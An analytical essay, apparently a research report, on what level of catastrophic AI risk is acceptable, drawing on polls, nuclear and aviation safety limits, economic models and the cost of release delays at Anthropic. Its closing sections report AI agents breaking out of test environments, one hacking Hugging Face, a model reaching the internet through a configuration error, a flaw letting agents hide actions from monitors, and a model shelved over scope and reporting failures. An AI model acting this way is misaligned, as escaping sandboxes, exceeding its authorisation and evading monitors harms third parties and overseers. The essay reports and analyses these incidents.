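Noetel also reports that 80% of survey respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that most would support even a 50-year delay. These answers measure people's willingness to wait for a safer outcome, so someone could support the delay and still prefer a 5% risk to never having the technology.

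Noetel, who led the research and favours stricter regulation, summarises the questions without quoting them. The meaning of the answers depends a good deal on whether respondents took "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths or the end of humanity.

He also reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that experts judge AI to be at least 4,000 times riskier. He compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 300 people on each plane, that is roughly 550,000 deaths a year, about 3,700 times the roughly 150 who die on commercial flights. The flight figure is based on accident counts, while the AI figure is based on forecasters' opinions. Respondents who want AI to be as safe as flying probably haven't compared expected deaths, so the 94% is better evidence that people want high standards than that they have a particular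 threshold in mind.

Most other polls don't measure how much risk people will accept. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, lists a Future of Life Institute survey in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever build it. "Proven safe" literally means zero risk, but respondents may have meant a small risk, as people do when they call aeroplanes safe. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two-thirds said AI was moving too fast and 46% said its risks outweighed its benefits. Someone worried about jobs or privacy could give both answers without thinking about catastrophe.

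### How much weight the polls can bear

A defender of the developers can reply that people accept large risks all the time. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, which comes to a risk of roughly 1% over an 80-year life. Most people accept that risk to get around, so it seems odd to refuse the same risk when the reward is 20 more years of life.

The two risks are alike for someone who cares only about their own survival, but very different for a society. A 1% lifetime risk of dying on the roads means that about one person in a hundred dies and the rest carry on, whereas a 1% risk of extinction means a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. Drivers also have some control over their own risk and get the benefit of the journey. So a person can rationally accept one risk and reject the other, though only if they care about something beyond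 their own life.

The defender has a stronger case in arguing that the polls are unstable. In October 2025 Roy Morgan asked Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 25% said yes. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* describes an earlier survey in which about a third judged it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. The longer period explains some of the difference, but fewer people agreed that AI "presents a risk" of extinction than that extinction was at least "moderately likely", even though the first claim should be much easier to agree with.

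Answers also vary widely when the wording stays the same. Public First found that 48% of people in Britain agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with it, and a survey a year later in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

Kestin and Soares also measured how quickly opinions can change. In March 2026 Soares, who heads a research institute that wants superintelligence stopped, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and then answered questions for most of an hour. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.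 The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so these figures can't be generalized to the public.

However, all of these results concern probability or priority, and the risk a person will accept could stay the same even if their estimate of the danger doubled. Nobody in the Harvard audience said how much risk they would accept. Some poll results also change little when the question is reworded. In 2023 YouGov repeated a question about AI ending humanity, but listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and asked only those who hadn't called it impossible how concerned they were. The share of Americans who were concerned hardly changed.

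Pollsters could easily test whether the 1% answer reflects a real threshold by offering different groups a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.001%. If about half refused in every group, the answer would show a general dislike of the bargain, not of a 1% risk in particular. If refusals fell steadily as the risk shrank, the public would have something like a threshold. Without such a test, the Australian result is best taken as evidence that many people are very cautious, though the exact risk they would accept is uncertain.

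The public also doesn't share a single threshold for acceptable risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which found optimism about AI concentrated among men and the better-off. People ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of messages with 1,063 people, extinction was the theme least likely to mobilise them. Voters may therefore hold strict views on acceptable risk but never press a government to act on them.

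### Limits for reactors and airliners

Governments usually have a specialist agency decide how safe a reactor should be, rather than polling the public. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing the technology's benefits against its possible harm. The developer then has to show that its product is safe enough. Frontier AI developers have mostly set the acceptable level of risk themselves and also made the case that their products meet it.

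The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one accident per 10,000 years of operation. With about 95 reactors running, that allows nearly a 1% chance each year of such an accident somewhere in the country. The benchmark is less generous than it sounds because a core can be damaged without killing anyone. Nobody is known to have died from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example. The commission's benchmark for a large early release of radiation is ten times stricter.

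Aviation regulators require that each kind of failure capable of destroying an airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. This is the 10⁻⁹ standard in the title of JDA Solutions' *The promise of AI's power and application of Aviation's 10⁻⁹ safety risk*. At 100 million flight hours a year, it would allow each kind of failure to cause an average of about one crash a decade.

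These limits can't simply be copied to AI, because they apply to different units and to much smaller harms. One way to adjust for size is to hold the expected number of deaths constant. If a regulator tolerates a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, the equivalent for an accident that kills all 8.2 billion people alive is about one in 8 trillion each year. No test could show that an AI system met that limit, or that many existing human activities do. Regulators also weigh benefits, so they would set a looser limit for a technology that cured most diseases than for one that made electricity slightly cheaper.

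Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt, argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They are right that the gap is large, because the limits for reactors and airliners remain far below 10% after any plausible allowance for benefits or conversion from flight hours to years. But the comparison can't show whether the right limit for AI is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

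Proposals for AI thresholds mostly don't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says governments could use thresholds to decide when a system needs further assessment or safeguards, but that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". Developers' policies generally rely on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Crossing one triggers stronger safeguards, but the policies generally don't specify how much risk the company will accept once those safeguards are in place. Without a number, a promise to keep risk "acceptable" could mean 0.01% or 10%.

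Scher and colleagues propose limits on computing power instead. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Inspectors can check such a limit by tracking chips, but they can't check a probability that way. But nobody knows how much computing power makes a system dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low, and some existing models already exceed it.

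### What a lower risk is worth

Economists often estimate how much people pay for small improvements in safety, or demand for accepting small dangers, instead of asking them for a threshold. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use about the same value per life saved.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the value of a statistical life, $10 million, to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lay ten to twenty years ahead, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

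The calculation assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1% risk as a 0.01% risk. That can't hold as the risk keeps growing, since each person would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. It also assumes that the payment eliminates the risk and that people have American incomes. But it counts only what people would pay to avoid their own deaths, and leaves out what they would pay to protect children, strangers or future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model and finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

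A 1% risk could still be acceptable on these figures. Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer. A person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk would also accept that risk for a benefit worth slightly more. Twenty extra years of life would be worth far more on the same valuation, so the half of Australians who refused either are much more cautious than the economists' figure implies or were thinking of more than their own lives.

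Jones then considers that spending may not work. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, though it is zero in a third of them.

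These results don't fit the rule he starts from. By that rule, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year's. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because the spending lowers the risk too little. Spending 15.8% would be right if the risk were 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range.

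On Jones's assumptions, the simpler figure of $100,000 is still the most that removing a 1% risk is worth to one person. It can also be used to compare roughly what the same safeguard is worth to a country and to a company. Removing the risk is worth up to $34 trillion for 340 million Americans, but only up to $500 million for a company that counted only the lives of its 5,000 staff. A safeguard that cost $1 billion would be worth far more to the country than it cost, but that company would decline it unless law, reputation or conscience made it count other people too.

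## What waiting costs developers and the public

A developer that holds a system back usually means to release it later, so the choice is often between launching now and launching later. Someone who loses little from a delay will wait even for a small gain in safety, but someone who loses a lot may not. Delay can hurt anyone who hopes that AI will make them richer or keep them alive. A company can also lose sales while still having to pay its bills.

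### Discounting

Economists express impatience as a discount rate, which sets how much less a gain or loss counts for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 3%, a benefit ten years away counts for 74% of what it would be worth today, and one fifty years away counts for 23%. At 5%, the figures are 61% and 9%.

Suppose a safe launch would make every later year twice as good, and a catastrophe would end everything. A person who could only launch now or never would accept up to a 50% risk of catastrophe, whatever her discount rate, because a 50% chance of a future twice as good is worth as much as a certain future without the launch.

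Now suppose that the risk is 10% today and ten years of research would lower it to 5%. If the future is worth 1 without AI and 2 with it, launching now is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. For someone with a discount rate of 1%, the next ten years make up 9.5% of the value of the future, so waiting is worth 0.095 + 0.905 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.81, slightly more than launching now. For someone with a discount rate of 3%, those years make up 25.6% of the value, so waiting is worth 1.67 and launching now is better. The two people disagree about when to launch, even though they would accept the same risk if the choice were now or never.

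### The lives that a delay might cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The fatal condition is ageing and disease. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

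An example shows how he can reach that conclusion. Someone with 40 years left to live is offered a technology that will either kill her at once or let her live another 400 years. She would gain 360 years or lose 40, so her acceptable-risk threshold is 360/(360 + 40), or 90%. If she discounts future years at 3% a year, the threshold falls to about 31%. Discounting makes her more cautious because the risk is immediate and most of the reward is centuries away.

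Fear of death may therefore make an executive want to hurry rather than be careful, if they expect AI to cure ageing.

Waiting makes sense on this view if research lowers the risk faster than people die. A little over 60 million people, about 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths, the chance of extinction at launch is 20% today, and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A person who cared only about living to see a safe launch, and whose yearly chance of dying stayed the same, would choose the following delays.

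| Yearly chance of dying | Roughly whose chance that is | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A healthy young adult | 17 years |
| 0.3% | A 45-year-old | 12 years |
| 0.75% | The world average | 8 years |
| 5% | An 80-year-old | None |

People who agree about the danger and care only about their own survival can still want very different launch dates. How quickly research reduces the risk matters just as much. If each year of research removed only half a percentage point of risk, someone with the average chance of dying would launch immediately.

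For many of the cases he models, Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). A late pause makes sense if researchers learn more from testing a finished system than from preparing for one. But a competitor close behind can do the most damage to a developer that waits at that stage, and Shulman thought competition would deny developers this testing time.

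The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom says in his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk whoever bears it, but left it for future work that might never happen. In the comments, he adds that he wouldn't defend the paper's narrower stance as the correct one, and agrees that people's wish for their children to have happy lives favours a later date, while the same wish for their parents favours an earlier one. For someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live, a delay of a few decades is a very small loss compared with extinction, so almost any reduction in the risk would justify the delay.

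The argument also assumes that only superintelligence can save these lives. If ordinary medicine or the narrower AI systems that already help researchers could slow ageing within a few decades, fewer people would die because of the wait.

### How much extra growth is worth

People might gain more than longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could speed up economic growth but also cause extinction. In a lecture summarised by Markus' Academy (2023), Jones presented two models in which a planner decides for society whether to use AI. The first starts with logarithmic utility, so every doubling of income is worth the same.

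The trade-off is easy to work out with round numbers. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. After *T* years of progress, a year of life is worth 6 + 0.1*T*. One more year of progress adds 0.1 to that value and puts 1% of it at risk, so the planner should stop when

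0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1*T*),

which gives *T* = 40. By then people consume about 55 times as much as today, but there was a 33% chance that they would not survive to enjoy it.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling of income is worth half as much as the one before. The planner then stops after four and a half years, having run a 4.4% risk of extinction.

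Jones also considers the possibility that AI reduces mortality. That favours taking more risk, because someone who has little use for more money may still want to live many more years. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing AI development to Jones's model. Its author announced in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that with the corrected code, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

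### When patience increases the risk people will take

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for society would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year unless AI controls the economy, in which case humanity either dies out at once or enjoys much faster growth forever. The following thresholds assume that this faster growth is 30% a year.

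| Discount rate | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 1.5 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

In the first column of thresholds, a planner who cares more about the distant future takes more risk, because the danger is immediate and the benefits keep growing. The patient in the earlier example accepted more risk for the same reason.

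With risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, a more patient planner mostly takes less risk. At these levels, there is a limit to how good money can make life, and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it. AI would only get them there sooner, which is worth little to a patient planner. Growiec and Prettner claim generally that a more patient population would accept more immediate risk, but their figures show this clearly only when risk aversion is low.

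If the catastrophe would come later, impatient planners accept more risk. The paper also calculates how far away guaranteed extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it in exchange for 30% growth until then. With risk aversion of 1.5, it would have to be 3,567 years away at a discount rate of 0.2%, but only 118 years away at 5%. With risk aversion of 1 and a discount rate of 5%, the planner would accept extinction after 30 years.

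The very low thresholds in the table depend on an odd choice of units. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. Their published figures can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a yearly amount in dollars divided by a minimum of $1. With risk aversion of 1.5, life would already be 99.5% as good as money could ever make it, so no amount of growth could justify a risk of more than about 0.5%. Raising the minimum to $1,000 a year would increase the threshold at a 3% discount rate from 0.28% to about 9%. With risk aversion of 1, the same change would increase it from 45% to 68%. The paper is still good evidence that attitudes to risk matter much more than patience, but not that a reasonable planner would refuse a 1% risk.

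### Whether developers are more impatient than the public

Nobody seems to have measured the discount rates of frontier developers' leaders or staff, so any claim that they are unusually impatient must rely on indirect evidence.

The ages of AI company leaders don't suggest that they are more eager than the public for AI that could save their lives. Altman is 41, Amodei 43, Hassabis 50 and Musk 55, so they are near the average age of American adults. If people wanted AI soon mainly for that reason, the old and the seriously ill, few of whom run AI companies, would be the most impatient.

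Wealth could make a person either more or less willing to accept risk. A billionaire gains less from economic growth than a farm worker in a poor country does, so he has less reason to risk his life for it. But he may care more about living longer, because money can buy him almost everything else. He can also expect to be among the first to get an expensive new treatment, while the farm worker might wait decades.

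Developers may also differ from the public in how much they care about future generations. Anthropic's legal purpose includes "the long-term benefit of humanity", and some of its early supporters came from a movement that takes the interests of future people very seriously. A founder with those values might be more patient than the average voter. But a stated purpose doesn't establish how much a founder cares about future people, and by the reasoning above, a patient founder might also accept a larger risk now for a much better future.

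The public may be quite patient, if the Australian survey's support for a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% is a guide. About 7% of people now alive would die in those ten years, so if AI could have saved them all, the delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than the lower risk would prevent. Supporters presumably doubted that AI would save so many people, or cared about more than the survival of those now alive. Most respondents also supported a 50-year delay, though many of them would die before it ended.

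Growiec and Prettner suggest a different reason developers might take more risk. They expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make the decision, and think such people's careers suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. If executives had a risk aversion of 1 and the public 1.5, the executives' threshold at a 3% discount rate would be 45% and the public's 0.28%. With the $1,000 minimum, the thresholds would be 68% and 9%. Either gap would be a very large bias, but the paper has no data on executives' attitudes to risk.

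### How quickly a model loses its value

Discounting hardly matters to a company over a few months. Mowshowitz puts the interest rate on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%, and at that rate a payment three months late loses about 2% of its value. A model released late can lose far more, because rivals keep launching better or cheaper ones.

Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) suggests that new models drive the company's growth. A six-month delay wouldn't necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, since many customers switch to the newest Claude because it is available and would have kept paying for the old one.

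Prices also fall quickly. According to Morningstar figures in Yeni Safak, the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, an average of about 38% every three months. The best models lose value more slowly. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by only 20% in September. But a company that finishes a model in January and waits until April to sell it has three fewer months to earn back its cost.

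Anthropic's results suggest that customers respond to a weak release within months. Its revenue grew 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular versions of Claude Opus and an impressive new model from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer. Anthropic described a similar loss when it warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less constrained rivals.

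### What Anthropic owes for computing power

Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals* (2026) explains. Published totals for these contracts differ by almost a factor of two. The lowest counts only payments that Anthropic must make regardless of how its business does. The highest is a New York Times tally of every contract in the prospectus, which Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Some of the totals in between are less reliable because they come from leaked drafts that Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) describes secondhand.

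| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Firm commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers | Yeni Safak |
| About $450 billion | Cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz |
| $518 billion | Long-term computing commitments in a draft from September | Freedom Bunker |
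| $600 billion to $750 billion | Commitments in an October draft, the higher figure including deals still under negotiation | Freedom Bunker |
| Up to $807 billion | All contracts in the public prospectus, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |

Anthropic may not have to pay the highest total. Some of it depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, and up to $120.5 billion is for a SpaceX contract running into 2029 that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times quotes the prospectus as saying that the SpaceX payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic cancelled, it would still owe roughly $9.3 billion for the notice period, more than half of its third-quarter revenue.

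Anthropic has to make its committed payments whether or not it delays a model, so they aren't themselves a cost of delay. But they prevent the company from cutting its costs when revenue falls short. A software company that rented servers by the hour could rent fewer during a pause, while Anthropic would lose almost a dollar of profit for every dollar of lost sales. A long enough delay could also leave it unable to make the payments. However, Anthropic could use some of the idle capacity for safety testing.

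### What a three-month delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. How much it would lose by launching its next major model three months late depends mainly on how customers would react. The estimates below assume that its revenue catches up as soon as the new model launches and, except in the last row, that its existing models stay on sale.

| Effect of the delay | Revenue lost in three months |
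|---|---|
| Customers move 5% of their spending to rivals | $0.8 billion |
| Revenue stays level instead of growing by 20% | $3.4 billion |
| Revenue stays level instead of growing by 45% | $7.6 billion |
| All revenue from models under six months old disappears | $13.4 billion |

A loss of $3 billion to $8 billion seems a reasonable guess for a delay that stopped growth completely. The last row is far too pessimistic, because customers would keep using a good model if its replacement were late.

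PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor analysis, supports the lower estimates. It argues that a benchmark lead fades within 6 to 12 months, while switching costs keep customers for longer. But most customers pay by usage, and the five largest provide about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Losing an average customer among those five would reduce revenue by about $840 million every three months.

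Anthropic could survive such a delay, since a loss of $7.6 billion would be about 3% of its cash reserves and listing proceeds combined. The damage would be much greater if customers left for good. If the delay permanently reduced the company's value by 10%, its owners would lose $150 billion at the offer price.

If Anthropic launched an ordinary model late, the public would lose much less than the company would. Most customers would use an older Claude or a rival's model in the meantime, and rivals would gain much of what Anthropic lost. Suppose the delay cost Anthropic $7.6 billion but cost society as a whole, including Anthropic, only $1 billion, and the extra testing made a $5 trillion disaster less likely. The public would benefit from waiting if the testing lowered the chance of the disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points. Anthropic could lose at most its $1.5 trillion value, so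 on financial grounds it would wait only if the testing lowered the chance by more than about 0.5 points. For any reduction in between, the company would want to launch on time and the public would want it to wait.

The $1 billion is a guess, and it would be much too low for a system that could cure major diseases. By Bostrom's reasoning, a three-month delay to a system that could prevent almost all deaths would mean about 15 million more deaths. No model on sale in 2026 comes close to that, so this argument does little to justify developers hurrying their current releases.

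### Shorter tests and rivals' launch dates

The clearest public evidence that competition affects release dates comes from OpenAI. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

OpenAI also faced complaints about rushed tests. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could have this effect, since a computer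 can run many standard tests overnight, but automated tests mainly check for known dangers. They don't speed up the work of a person who needs weeks to discover a new one.

The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic chose the date because of OpenAI, or that it tested the model less. Commercial pressure also doesn't always determine the schedule. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

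Anthropic increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Faster research may make testing harder to finish on time, even if nobody cuts the time allowed for it. A three-month test is a minor inconvenience if a new model appears once a year, but it takes up most of the time between models if one appears every four months.

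### Pressure from the stock market

Investors can react badly to slower growth. The same article reports that some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an event. The founders' combined 10% stake lost about $50 billion on paper. The shares rose above the higher valuation when trading began in November, but a chief executive who has seen such a fall knows that a disappointing quarter can sharply reduce a company's valuation.

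OpenAI decided not to list in 2026. According to Yeni Safak, Altman called going public this year "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027 to see how investors receive its rival. This reason is commercial, so the decision is little evidence that OpenAI wants to protect its safety work from shareholders. Staying private spares OpenAI from publishing quarterly results, but its private investors also want growth. The public also learns less about OpenAI while it stays private. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's release cycle and contracts comes from its prospectus. Investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading, so it is more reliable than statements that carry no such legal risk.

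A defender of Anthropic can reply that its shareholders have little power to hurry it. The founders hold most of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, reports the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. If Amodei wanted to delay a model for three months, a fund manager who objected could sell her shares but couldn't remove him.

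This protection works, but only against people who act through votes. Customers can still leave, suppliers still expect payment, and employees who hold shares may move to a rival if the share price falls. Anthropic may also need to raise more money, and investors who expect it to put safety ahead of profit may offer less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation.

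The founders hold most of the votes, so they can resist shareholder pressure to launch early or to wait. The decision therefore depends largely on their own judgement and on how much they want to win.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh profit against its public purpose, which gives its directors legal protection if they delay a profitable model for the sake of safety. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they need a stake of 2% or $2 million, whichever is smaller. A person harmed by one of Anthropic's models couldn't sue the directors for giving her safety too little weight, though she might be able to sue over the harm itself.

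## What developers' costly choices reveal

Anthropic's directors can legally put safety ahead of profit, but they might never do so. What a developer gives up is better evidence of its priorities than its legal powers or promises. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, citing safety, so outsiders can compare what the two companies say with what they do.

### When an action is informative

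A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for an insincere sender. Suppose the public's trust is worth $3 billion to any developer, and a two-month pause would cost it $4 billion in sales. A developer that cares about the danger values the extra safety at $2 billion, so the pause has a net cost of $2 billion, which is less than the trust is worth, and it pauses. A developer that doesn't care would lose $4 billion in sales to gain $3 billion worth of trust, so it doesn't pause. The public can therefore tell the two apart.

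This works only if the lost sales are between $3 billion and $5 billion. If they were $2 billion, both developers would pause and the public would learn nothing. If they were $6 billion, neither would, so refusing a very expensive pause doesn't prove that a developer is careless.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. The sender can tie its hands with a public promise it would be embarrassing to break. It can accept a cost it knows from the start it won't recover (a sunk cost), or commit to ongoing costs, such as those of regular checks (an installment cost). It can also accept an upfront cost that it may later recover (a reducible cost). Much safety work has reducible costs, because a more reliable model is easier to sell.

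To judge a developer's action, it helps to ask what the developer gave up, whether it acted before or after harm occurred, whether the law or bad publicity left it little choice, and whether its rivals gained while it held back.

A pause is weaker evidence that a developer is careful when the developer is under public pressure, because a careless developer is then more likely to pause too. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful one would pause 90% of the time and a careless one 10%. Seeing a pause should raise the outsider's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 90%. After a scandal, a careless developer might pause 60% of the time to placate customers and regulators. If a careful one would still pause 90% of the time, seeing a pause should raise the estimate only to 60%.

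### The pauses of August and September

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments. In OpenAI's case, they did so to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August.

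Anthropic, too, halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training the others on 1 October.

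| Action | What the company gave up | Before or after harm | Outside pressure | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training on models for release, and a delay to its largest run | After the attack on Hugging Face, but before it released GPT-6 Astra | Heavy publicity | Anthropic also halted some work |
| Anthropic's August halts | Several weeks of some training and outside testing | After its agents had broken out | Heavy publicity | OpenAI also paused |
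| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training and internal use, and one model for good | After the model reached the internet | Heavy publicity | Anthropic released two models |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A launch planned for October | Before release | Heavy publicity | Anthropic had just released two models |

None of these actions gave a rival much of a head start. OpenAI kept working on its customer-facing products in August, according to Fortune (2026), and it released a new model on 22 September, in the middle of its second pause.

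OpenAI said that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is less than 0.002% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The estimate excludes engineers' time and training delays, which may well have cost far more.

The continuing costs are more informative than the pauses, because a developer that wanted only good headlines could end a pause once the story faded. OpenAI pays for monitoring every day. It now requires automated monitors on its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes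 to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should stop the activity. OpenAI also has selfish reasons to pay for monitoring, since it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or take their business elsewhere.

OpenAI denied that it was simply reacting to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and one of its decisions supports that denial. On 7 August, before releasing Astra, the company determined that the model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking danger in its safety framework, and it kept many Astra projects paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model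 specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI could have delayed that finding or described the danger more mildly. But few people would have believed a mild description after the attack, so OpenAI had less to lose from the admission than it would have had in June.

Outsiders also had little say in when the pauses ended. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but the company decides what counts as unacceptable and whether a risk qualifies. It announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so for about three weeks the public didn't know the September pause had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems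 earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September is better evidence of concern for the public than either pause, because the company gave up a launch before customers had the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users.

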